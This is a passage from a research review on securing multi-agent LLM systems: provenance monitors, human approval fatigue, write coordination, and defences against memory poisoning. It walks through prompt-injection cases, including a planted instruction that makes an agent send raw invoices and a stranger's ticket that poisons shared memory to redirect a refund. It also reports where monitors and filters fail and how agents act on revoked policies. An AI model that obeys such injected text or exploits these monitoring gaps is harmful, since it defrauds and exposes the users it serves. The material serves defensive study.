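Some harms that build up over several harmless-looking steps are harder to track than spending. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it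 would break the user's instruction.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which sources went into each file and checks this history before anything leaves. Agents based on two small open models carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs without the monitor, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs with the monitor. In a separate test on 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor caught 69 with a complete log, 51 when parts of the log were missing, and only 16 without its record of those steps.

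### Violations that no single run reveals

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a monitor with a perfect record of the entire run cannot detect some violations. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but may not reveal why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the meeting is a confidential interview but the calendar is otherwise the same, and the assistant offers slot 11. The user is free in both slots, so each offer is true and permitted. But the assistant's choice depends on whether the meeting is an interview, so someone who noticed the pattern could infer that the user had an interview.

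Simplified, the rule that the assistant broke applies to every pair of runs t and t′:

if D(t) = D(t′), then O(t) = O(t′)

D is everything the assistant may base its answer on, such as the request and the free slots, and O is what it discloses. The assistant must disclose the same thing whenever D is the same.

A single run cannot break the rule, because a violation requires two runs with different disclosures. A monitor that sees only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, so it catches no violations of this kind. A more intelligent monitor would do no better, because a single run does not contain the evidence.

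A designer can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message once the assistant has read why the user is busy, or someone can compare runs, live or in a later audit. Comparison is less conclusive for language models because they choose partly at random. The assistant might have offered slot 11 by chance, so an auditor needs many runs and even then gets only statistical evidence. Prevention is simpler where possible. If the assistant sees only free and busy times, the reasons cannot affect its answer.

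The refund team could have the same problem. Suppose the company forbids the Payer from considering a customer's health. Two customers each report a late parcel in otherwise identical tickets, but only the one who mentions an illness gets a refund. Either decision would look reasonable by itself. An auditor would have to rerun the ticket many times with and without the illness and compare the results. The theorem does not apply to unverified accounts or exceeded budgets, because a single run is enough to detect them.

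Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge the calendar example one action at a time. Eight never blocked it in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked it in three. When the same models were shown both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. This illustrates the theorem but hardly tests it, since no single action was wrong. It is unclear how often agents commit such violations in practice, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed none in 80 trials.

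A separate experiment tested a live agent on a different kind of violation, one that a monitor can detect within a single run. Each disclosure from a calendar was acceptable on its own, but together they could exceed what the user had consented to. An agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded this limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. With a guard that tracked the total disclosed, it never did, and that guard blocked none of 120 legitimate runs. Of the experiments covered here, this one comes closest to testing a write budget, although it limited information rather than money and used a single artificial task. The result also depended on the model, since Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

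### When human approval helps

Code can check an account number against a list, but it cannot phone a supplier to ask whether the company has changed banks. Many systems therefore require a person to approve important actions. Frequent requests cause approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people gradually paying less attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The experiment replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate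 fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that reviews each command automatically, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers may also have been less careful than people at work, because a mistake in the test environment could not damage anything of theirs. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files in real use and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, which overlap with the 80, the approval request gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

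Past approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust. A system that learned from the refund team's approvals might wrongly infer that the team wanted to approve everything.

Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or rejected every action individually, while others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of approval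 requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, by 20.1 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually agreed when the system asked. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

Giving reviewers better information helps more. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

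| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved (percent) | Legitimate requests approved (percent) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact values as well | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of arranging it better is uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse at work, where unsafe requests would be rare and reviewers would have less reason to expect one.

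People seem to pay more attention to larger and less frequent decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its coding agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those users may simply have disliked the plan, so this is weak evidence about safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

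The refund team could rely on the ceiling and the budgets for ordinary refunds, and require a person's approval only for changes to the payout account. The approval request should show the old account number, the new one, and the customer's ticket where the new one first appeared. If the request shows only the new number, the reviewer can check only its format.

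## Should only one agent write to a shared workspace?

Even if every call passes its checks, the result can still be wrong when two honest agents change the same thing at once. Suppose the refund team adds a second Scribe to keep up with the tickets. Both Scribes open the case record, each adds a line to its own copy, and each saves the whole record. The second save erases the line saved by the first Scribe, and neither Scribe gets an error. Database engineers call this a lost update. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time, and work was silently lost in all 20 trials.

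A stale read, in which an agent acts on information that has since changed, is harder to notice. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads a file containing a function called f_A and starts writing a program that uses it. A second agent then renames the function to func_A. Each agent does its job correctly, but the program now calls a function that doesn't exist. Agents are especially prone to stale reads because tool calls take milliseconds, but a model may reason for seconds or minutes between a read and a write, which gives other agents plenty of time to change what it read.

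The simplest remedy is a single-writer rule, under which many agents may read and advise but only one makes changes.

### Cognition's change of position

The best-known advocate of this rule is Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin (he is not the Yan who studied permission rules). In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagined two agents copying the game Flappy Bird, one drawing the background and the other the bird. Even if both have the full instructions, they may choose different visual styles because neither sees the other's choices. Each action involves many small decisions that the instructions don't cover, and agents working in parallel make them differently. Yan recommended using a single agent that works through the task in sequence.

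Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent systems now worked, mostly ones in which "writes stay single-threaded". In one pattern, a second agent reviews Devin's code without seeing the conversation that produced it. Cognition found that the review works best this way, partly because models reason less well when their context is long. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, and Yan classes about 58 percent of them as severe. Devin then decides which of the reported bugs to fix, based on the user's instructions.

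In another pattern, a cheaper model does the work and can ask a stronger one for advice. The results were disappointing at first because the cheaper model was bad at judging when it needed help. The pattern worked better when both models were strong.

Cognition also lets a manager agent split a large job among several copies of Devin. This fits the rule less neatly, since each copy does its own part of the work. Yan describes a manager that divides the work and combines the results, and calls free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

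All of this is a company's account of its own product, not a controlled test. Yan gives no comparison with parallel writers on the same tasks, and the number of bugs a reviewer finds does not show how many remain. The admission that the cheaper model fell short does make the account more believable.

### Products with many writers

Other companies report success with many agents writing. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks for just under $20,000. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. The agents often made conflicting changes but could usually reconcile them.

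The method broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files in each test, which gave the agents different bugs to work on. Yan objects to such demonstrations, arguing that a compiler has a simple test of success, which most software lacks. Carlini partly agrees, writing that the tests have to be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

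At Cursor, which makes a code editor, hundreds of agents built a web browser. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents first coordinated through a shared file with a lock that let only one update it at a time. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then let any agent write to the file unless it had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided hard tasks. Cursor eventually separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which each complete one.

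Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that the system peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour, partly because Cursor stopped requiring every change to be correct. Agents fixed one another's errors later, and the error rate stayed low and steady. That may be acceptable for an experimental browser, but a company would not want its refund team to make errors and fix them later.

Moonshot AI makes the boldest claims about how many agents can work together. *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* advertised up to 100 sub-agents and results 4.5 times faster than working in sequence, and *Agent Swarm* has since raised the limit to 300. But most of the company's examples involve searching, downloading or giving opinions, and when the agents write a long literature review, each takes its own sections. The speedup is therefore evidence for dividing up work that separates easily, not for letting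 300 agents edit the same thing.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* says agent teams are experimental and off by default, and warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's changes. It recommends a single session for edits to one file or for work with many dependencies.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether parallel writers are worth their cost. Lyu, Yin and Zhang had OpenAI's Codex build whole programs, either alone or with sub-agents that worked in the same folder. On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. The gains were also smaller than the average difference of about 7 points between two runs of the same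 setup on the same task, and more than half of the largest gain came from one task.

Sub-agents helped more on hard tasks, but mostly for reasons other than parallel writing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they added 8.8 points on average but nearly quadrupled the cost. Adding one sentence to a single agent's instructions, telling it to study the program it was copying and check its work against that program, added 6.7 points and raised the cost by half. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which already checks its work more thoroughly, sub-agents added only 2.8 points. In runs of up to 20 hours on three hard tasks, the team finished clearly ahead of the single agent at equal cost on one task and behind it on another.

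Speed can still justify the expense. On tasks that gave a written specification for a library, teams finished in 19 minutes on average, compared with 27 for a single agent. On the other benchmark, whose tests run the whole program, teams saved no time because no test could pass until an agent had connected the parts.

### Taking turns, dividing files and merging copies

Running agents one after another prevents them from interfering with each other. Each agent starts from the finished work of the last, provided it rereads what has changed. But using several agents this way saves no time over using one.

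Write partitioning gives each agent its own files. Anthropic recommends it for agent teams, and people also use it unprompted. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of developers using several coding agents, 11 of 14 participants divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One participant misjudged the division and spent longer reconciling the results than doing the work in sequence would have taken.

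Fork and merge gives each agent a separate copy of the workspace and combines the copies later. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built such a system, called CAID. A manager agent works out which parts of a program depend on which, and assigns only parts whose dependencies are finished. Each engineer agent edits its own copy, runs tests and submits its changes. The manager merges them into the main version. If they conflict with another engineer's changes, the engineer who submitted them must resolve the conflict.

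Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent and with a team of agents that shared one folder. In that team, the manager told each agent which files to edit. All three setups used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Setup | Reproducing research papers | Writing Python libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Shared folder, files assigned by instruction | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Separate copies, merged after testing | 63.3 | 59.1 |

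*Average score in percent.*

Telling each agent which files to edit helped with the libraries, whose structure shows where to split the work, but hurt slightly with the research papers, where the manager had to invent the structure. Giving each agent a separate copy worked best for both. The comparison does not test a partition enforced by code, because nothing stopped an agent in the shared folder from editing another agent's file.

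CAID, which uses separate copies, also cost about twice as much as the single agent on the papers and four times as much on the libraries. It took longer on both because it merges and tests submissions one at a time. Adding agents did not solve these problems. On the libraries, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four.

A deeper weakness of merging is that standard merge tools compare lines of text, so they can miss conflicts between files. In the example from Yang and colleagues, one agent changes the file that defines a function and the other changes the file that calls it. The two changes merge without a warning, and the program breaks. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes catching such conflicts earlier by having each agent declare what it intends to change, and what it assumes will stay the same, before it may write. Merging also requires a separate copy for each agent,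 and live systems, such as a company's bank account, can't be copied.

### Two correct agents and a faulty server

Lyu and colleagues, who built CoAgent, recorded a case of this kind on a live cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. (This is not the Lyu who studied Codex.) Each service runs from an image, a packaged version of its program. A faulty update had put the wrong image on three services, including one called geo. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare geo's canary, a trial copy that receives a small share of customers' traffic before a wider release. Without coordination between the agents, the run went as follows.

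1. A lists the services and finds three with the wrong image.
2. B reads geo's image, which is still the wrong one.
3. B creates the canary with that image.
4. A repairs the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident A was fixing. No alarm went off because the canary would receive no traffic until the next release.

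This would not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it along with the others. Database engineers call overlapping tasks serializable if their outcome matches that of running them one at a time in some order. These tasks were not serializable, because the outcome matches neither order.

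Separate write areas would not have helped, because the agents already had them. A changed only existing services, and B only created a new one. If R is the set of things an agent reads and W the set it writes, then

W_A ∩ W_B = ∅, but W_A ∩ R_B ≠ ∅ and W_B ∩ R_A ≠ ∅

The two agents never wrote to the same thing, but A changed the image that B had read, and B added to the list that A had read. To prevent this, a partition would have to keep each agent from reading anything another might change. That is rarely practical, because agents tend to search whole folders or list entire systems before they start.

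A single writer does not automatically prevent the problem either. Suppose A and B may only send proposals to a third agent, which makes all the changes. If that agent carries out both proposals as written, the canary still gets the faulty image, because B based its proposal on a stale read. When it makes each change, the writer has to check that the proposal's assumptions are still true.

### Locking, retrying and notifying

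Databases have two standard ways to make overlapping tasks serializable, and CoAgent adds a third. Lyu and colleagues tested all three on the canary case and nine other workloads.

With *locking*, an agent reserves whatever it reads or writes until it finishes. Several agents may share a lock for reading, but writing requires an exclusive lock. In the canary case, each agent held a read lock that blocked the other's write, so neither could continue (a deadlock). The system had to cancel B, undo its work and restart it after A finished.

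With *optimistic retry*, agents work without waiting, and the system checks at the end whether anything an agent read has changed. If so, that agent starts again. B had read the whole cluster, so A's repairs invalidated about 32 seconds of B's work. A database can repeat a failed task in milliseconds, but an agent may have to repeat minutes of reasoning. Optimistic retry also normally holds writes back until the final check, which many live systems don't allow.

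CoAgent's *notify-and-repair* protocol relies on the model's ability to judge whether a change matters. It works in four steps.

1. The system fixes an order for the agents at the start, here A and then B.
2. Both work at the same time, and their writes take effect immediately. Each agent's reads include the changes of agents earlier in the order and leave out those of later ones.
3. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has already read, the system sends the later agent the new value. That agent decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the parts that depended on it.
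4. If writes to the same thing happen in the wrong order, the system uses the inverses registered for them to undo and reapply them in the right one.

In the canary case, B received notice that geo's image had changed and corrected the canary with one command. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's change.

Notices travel only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other y to half of x. If they act at the same time, both values become 4. Each agent then learns that the value it read has changed and halves again, giving 2, then 1, and so on. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, and both stop.

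| Method | Canary case, seconds | Canary's image | Average speed on ten workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 50.2 | Correct | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 | Faulty | about 1.5 |
| Locking | 53.1 | Correct | 1.04 |
| Optimistic retry | 63.7 | Correct | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 | Correct | 1.4 |

*Speed is relative to running the agents one after another.*

Uncoordinated agents got the right result in only 13 percent of trials. CoAgent stayed within 5 percent of the correctness of one-at-a-time runs and used 15 percent more tokens. In five of its 100 trials, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, which used up nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. Optimistic retry was slower than one-at-a-time runs and used 83 percent more tokens. Cursor's trouble with locks also suggests that locking works poorly,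 although its agents had to manage the locks themselves and often did so badly.

Lyu and colleagues took ten tasks from existing benchmarks and designed a second task to conflict with each, so the 13 percent does not mean that uncoordinated agents usually fail. Every trial had only two agents, both running the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash. It is unclear how well the method would work with fifty agents, when one early change could trigger notices to dozens of others.

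CoAgent also needs information about what every tool reads and writes, so its agents can't use an unrestricted shell. Instead, a separate agent that can inspect the system but not change it builds tools on request. On 71 cluster-repair tasks, an agent limited to these tools completed 63, while one with an unrestricted shell completed 45 and took longer. L3M's agents, by contrast, solved fewer tasks without a shell. CoAgent's tools may have helped because they accumulated over the 71 tasks and provided clues about which faults to look for.

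The protocol would save the refund team little time. A payment cannot be fully undone, so CoAgent holds it back until every agent earlier in the order has finished. The agents could read tickets in parallel, but the refunds would go out more or less in turn.

### Orderly writes can still be malicious

Serializability guarantees that the outcome is the same as if the agents had acted one at a time in some order. The refund team's agents took turns when the malicious ticket came in, and the payout account still changed, so even perfect coordination would not have prevented the fraud.

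CoAgent's guarantee also depends on cooperative agents. Lyu and colleagues assume that each agent would do its task correctly if it ran alone, acts only through registered tools and responds properly to notices. The software can enforce the use of registered tools, but it cannot make a hijacked agent repair its work honestly. The notices might even help an attacker, because if a hijacked agent writes a false account number, CoAgent sends it straight to later agents that had read the old one. The system would need to attach integrity labels to its notices as well as to ordinary messages.

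Having a single writer improves security because the other agents need no write tools. The company then has one set of credentials to restrict and one stream of calls to check. But every other agent's output reaches the one agent that can act, which makes it the obvious target for a confused deputy attack. Yan's original advice, that agents should share their full histories to keep decisions consistent, increases this risk. In the refund team, the writer would receive the stranger's ticket as part of the Reader's history. Giving the writer more context therefore helps coordination but weakens protection against prompt injection.

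A single writer can also become a bottleneck. Cursor once had an integrator agent that approved and merged the work of hundreds of others. Lin removed it because everything had to queue for it, and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

The rule works better when it applies to each resource instead of the whole system. One agent could issue refunds, another could change payout accounts, and a third could write to the case record. They could work at the same time, and none would hold all the authority. If the record needs two Scribes, the database can give it a version number that rises with every save, and accept a save only if

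version the Scribe read = current version

The slower Scribe then gets an error and has to reread the record, which prevents the lost update. This check covers only the record, so if the Payer issues a refund because the record shows that nobody has paid the customer yet, the refund tool should confirm that again at the moment of payment.

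## Who may write to the memory that agents share?

A version number stops two Scribes from erasing each other's lines, but it doesn't determine whether a line belongs in the case record. Many agents have a persistent memory, a store of notes that is kept after a session ends. When an agent starts a task, software searches the store for relevant entries and copies them into the agent's context.

Writing to shared memory is a side effect, just as making a payment is, even though no money moves and nobody outside the company receives anything. The entry changes what other agents will later read as fact ("this customer's card has expired") or as permission ("refunds for this customer may go to the account on file").

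*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats memory poisoning largely as a problem of who authorised the write. An attacker doesn't need access to the memory store, because any text an agent reads can influence what it saves. Controlling writes therefore means restricting which sources the text can come from, as well as which agents can save it.

### From a stranger's ticket to a later refund

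Suppose the company lets the Payer send a refund to a bank account listed in the case record if the customer's card has expired. A stranger then writes in, posing as a customer.

1. The stranger asks about a parcel and adds that the card has expired and refunds should go to account 4471. The Scribe records: "Card expired. Refunds to account 4471, as agreed."
2. No refund is due that day. The session ends, and any integrity label that existed only in the agents' contexts disappears.
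3. Three weeks later, the real customer reports a damaged lamp. The Payer looks up the customer, finds the Scribe's line and sends $40 to the stranger.

The later ticket is genuine, so inspecting it reveals nothing. The Scribe has also recorded a claim as an agreement. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made agents rely on the claim less.

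### PerMIT hides untrusted memory until someone approves it

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends Willison's two-model design to memory that lasts across sessions. A quarantined reader searches the untrusted entries. The protected agent, which has the tools, can read only what the user typed, what someone has approved and what it wrote itself. For anything else it gets a handle, much like the variable names in Willison's design.

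If the Scribe and the Payer were both protected agents, the stranger's ticket would go through these steps.

1. The software stores the ticket as untrusted and gives the Scribe a handle.
2. The quarantined reader summarises the ticket for the case record. The summary is untrusted too, so the Scribe gets another handle.
3. Three weeks later, the Payer asks for the customer's refund account. It gets a handle that looks the same whether or not the reader found anything.
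4. The Payer calls the refund tool with the handle in place of an account number. The software pauses the call and displays the exact number, its source and the task.
5. A person or a separate model approves or rejects the number. Approval creates a trusted copy, which the Payer can reuse with the refund tool.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design, and a computer has checked the proofs for the core of the single-user version. *Action integrity* means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. *Reasoning integrity* compares two runs, r and r′, that start in the same state, with the same typed inputs and random choices, but may contain different untrusted content:

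if D(r) = D(r′), then B(r) = B(r′)

D is everything the software displayed to the user, including the decisions made there, and B is the agent's behaviour. An attacker can therefore change the agent's behaviour only by changing something on that display.

Neither property guarantees that the approver decides correctly. An approval also covers only a value and a tool, not a customer or a purpose, so once someone has approved account 4471 for one refund, the Payer could send another customer's refund there without asking again.

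Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a malicious email enters an assistant's memory and later leads it to send private data to the attacker. The attack works as well against undefended agents after 100 unrelated sessions as it does immediately. With a common type of retrieval memory, it succeeded 80 percent of the time on Kimi-K2.5 and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6. No attack succeeded on any of seven models when PerMIT used a model to approve requests. Even when the software approved every request, attacks succeeded at most 10 percent of the time on the four models tested that way, so hiding the text probably provides much of the protection.

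The benchmark has only 20 test attacks per setup, so each zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent, and nobody rewrote the attacks to fool the approving model. When the protected agent's own model did the checking, it also rejected 3 to 14 percent of legitimate requests. Two small separate models rejected 5 to 34 percent.

### MemLineage traces each entry to its sources

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) lets agents read untrusted memory but restricts the actions they can base on it. The writer signs each entry, and the software lists the entry's parents, which are the earlier entries that influenced it. A signature alone would not stop the refund to the stranger, because the Scribe did write the line, but the list of parents leads back to the ticket.

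Each parent has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strongly it influenced the new entry. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for content from outside. A new entry c takes the worst level among the parents p whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

T(c) = max T(p), over parents with w(p, c) > τ

Before a sensitive call, the software checks the memory entries that the call's values came from. If an entry is untrusted, the software can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove the entry and let the agent try again. It can also replace the suspect value with one from an authorised source, such as the card number in the company's order system. In 13 scripted cases where trusted and untrusted information appeared together, a rule that blocked every sensitive action let none of the legitimate tasks finish. Checking and replacing individual values let nine finish and blocked all the attacker's values.

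Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of summaries if every link's weight is above the threshold. The simplest way to ensure this is to give full weight to everything in the agent's context. But the lineage then grows with every summary, and one stranger's ticket can taint a long series of notes that barely used it. A model can judge the weights instead, at the risk of losing the label. In one scripted example, the weight of the kth link was

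w = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

This gives 0.90 for the first summary, 0.44 for the third and 0.22 for the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the entry still has the label after three summaries but has lost it by the fifth. The entry then counts as trusted, because that is the default when no parent exceeds the threshold. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent, but it also blocks legitimate instructions that users saved directly.

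Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of simulated attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. The agents followed a script, so this result confirms the logic but does not estimate a success rate. In a small test with a live model, Ouyang and Hou set up the agent to trust instructions in tool results. The attack succeeded in all six banking cases without MemLineage and in none with it.

### Origin-bound authority fixes an entry's power when it is written

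*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) has software decide what a memory entry may justify based on the channel its content came through, without estimating influence. Content from the user or an authenticated tool can justify an action, an agent's own note can only inform answers, and content from a web page or ticket can't justify an action. Anything derived from untrusted content remains untrusted. An entry's origin is therefore the source of its content, not the agent that wrote it. Otherwise, the Scribe could turn any ticket into a trusted note.

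This blocks three ways of disguising where text came from. An agent may paraphrase the text, a trusted tool may repeat it, or an attacker may plant several entries that agree. An untrusted value gains authority only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that specific action. The bank and the finance department's register could together confirm account 4471, but the Reader, Planner and Scribe could not, because they are repeating one ticket.

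Louck used a program to check these rules in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory entries and at most two sessions. No state allowed a forbidden action. A further argument, partly done by hand, extends the result towards systems of any size. Louck also compared types of defence on eight language models.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
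|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Judging an entry's content | 0 | 68 |
| Tracing lineage | 0 | 47 |
| Origin-bound authority | 0 | 0 |

*Percent, averaged over eight models.*

For the lineage row, Louck tested a reconstruction in which paraphrasing breaks the link to the source. MemLineage's simplest setting keeps that link if the agent retrieved the source just before writing. The 47 percent is therefore weaker evidence against MemLineage than it appears, because it shows what happens once the link is lost, not how often MemLineage would lose it.

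Origin-bound authority also depends on correct labels and independent sources. In a test where the attacker controlled two trusted sources with a shared upstream supplier, 67 percent of attacks succeeded when the software counted the sources separately, and none did when it counted them as one. Louck does not cover memory shared between agents, so applying the results to the refund team is an extrapolation. Untrusted entries can still mislead an agent into giving wrong answers.

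### Withdrawn policies that agents still follow

Knowing an entry's origin doesn't help when the entry was genuine but is now out of date. Suppose the finance manager records a policy that allows refunds to any bank account, then withdraws it after a fraud. Many memory products mark such an entry as revoked but keep it as a record.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether agents still act on revoked memory entries. They loaded five memory products with a withdrawn policy that permitted something harmful and a replacement that forbade it. For example, one withdrawn policy let a single person approve a software release. They then asked an agent an ordinary question and recorded whether it chose the safe or the unsafe action. The tests covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

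None of the products enforced revocation in every case. Cognee, langmem and mem0 failed to record the revocation when they had to infer it from plain text. Zep marked the policy as revoked but did not pass the mark on to the application. Graphiti recorded the revocation and showed the mark, but still returned the revoked policy. Mem0 also returned the revoked policy when Shen and colleagues wrote the mark themselves and switched off its default filter. In these last two setups, the revoked policy ranked above its replacement in every scenario, and agents chose the unsafe action in 43.1 percent of trials.

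| Protection | Unsafe choices (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1 |
| Telling the agent to ignore superseded facts | 37.2 |
| Checking the agent's choice afterwards | 18.1 |
| Withholding revoked entries from the agent | 0 |

The instruction helped little because the agent saw both policies without dates or marks and could not tell which one was superseded. The check afterwards had an unrealistic advantage because Shen and colleagues gave it the text of the revoked policy. More capable models were not reliably safer. The average also combines scenarios with very different results. Agents chose the unsafe action in 81.0 percent of trials when nothing in their instructions forbade it and in 12.9 percent when a rule did, although the two groups of scenarios also covered different situations.

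Withholding the revoked entry always worked if no agent had already acted on it. Shen and colleagues also tested agents with decoy tools that recorded attempts without carrying them out. The first agent tried to use a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs, then logged its decision in the shared memory. A second agent, given an ordinary task, tried the same action in 42 of those 62 runs. When a filter withheld revoked entries from the second agent, that agent still tried the action in 13.

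The filter removed the old policy but not the first agent's log, because the log was a new entry with no revocation mark. The log contained the policy's conclusion, so the second agent no longer needed the policy. Deleting the policy would also have left the log in place.

How often this happens depends on how the system saves decisions. In a version without tools, Shen and colleagues wrote each unsafe decision directly into memory. Later agents then made unsafe choices in 72 to 83 percent of runs, even with the filter on. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal process, which stored only 12 percent of them, later agents did so in 8 to 13 percent of runs. The refund team would be closer to the first case, because the Scribe's job is to record decisions.

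Asking a second agent that reads the same memory also adds little protection. In another experiment, a reviewer agent received its own question and never saw the first agent's proposal, yet it chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent had. When the first agent logged nothing, the reviewer still agreed with its unsafe choice 82 percent of the time, so most of the agreement came from the old policy, and the first agent's log added to it. Filtering every agent's reads from the start prevented all unsafe choices in 810 runs.

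A check on tool calls did not help in the decoy experiment. Agents tried to use a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs with the check, the same number as without it. But the check refused only certain shell commands, and the withdrawn policies led agents to actions it did not cover. Checking each call's values against the current policy, as ScopeGate does, might have worked better, but Shen and colleagues did not test this.

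For products that do not mark revoked entries, they built a guard that looks for contradictory entries and withholds the older one. When dates were missing, an early version used the search ranking to decide which entry was older. On one product, this made it withhold the current policy, and unsafe choices rose from 0 to 100 percent. The guard now keeps both entries and reports the conflict instead. It still sometimes withholds current facts, and on Zep it caught only 4 of 14 revoked entries.

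Cleaning up after a mistake therefore requires finding everything derived from the bad entry, and a record like MemLineage's could help. In a study that Lin and colleagues describe, an agent learned new skills from its earlier work. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

### Who can vouch for an entry?

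Useful information, such as a customer's new address, often comes from outsiders. In Louck's tests, agents completed 96 percent of tasks when there was a way to approve such information and 77 percent when there was not. Approval requires somebody to confirm each value, and Louck has no data on how often a working company has two independent sources for the same value.

Jiang and colleagues propose sharing this work. In their design for shared memory, an entry that ten users or agents have approved for a tool becomes available to everyone without further checks. Suppose an attacker controls two of the ten, and each honest reviewer has a 60 percent chance of spotting a poisoned entry. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, the chance that all eight honest ones miss it is

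0.4⁸ ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07 percent

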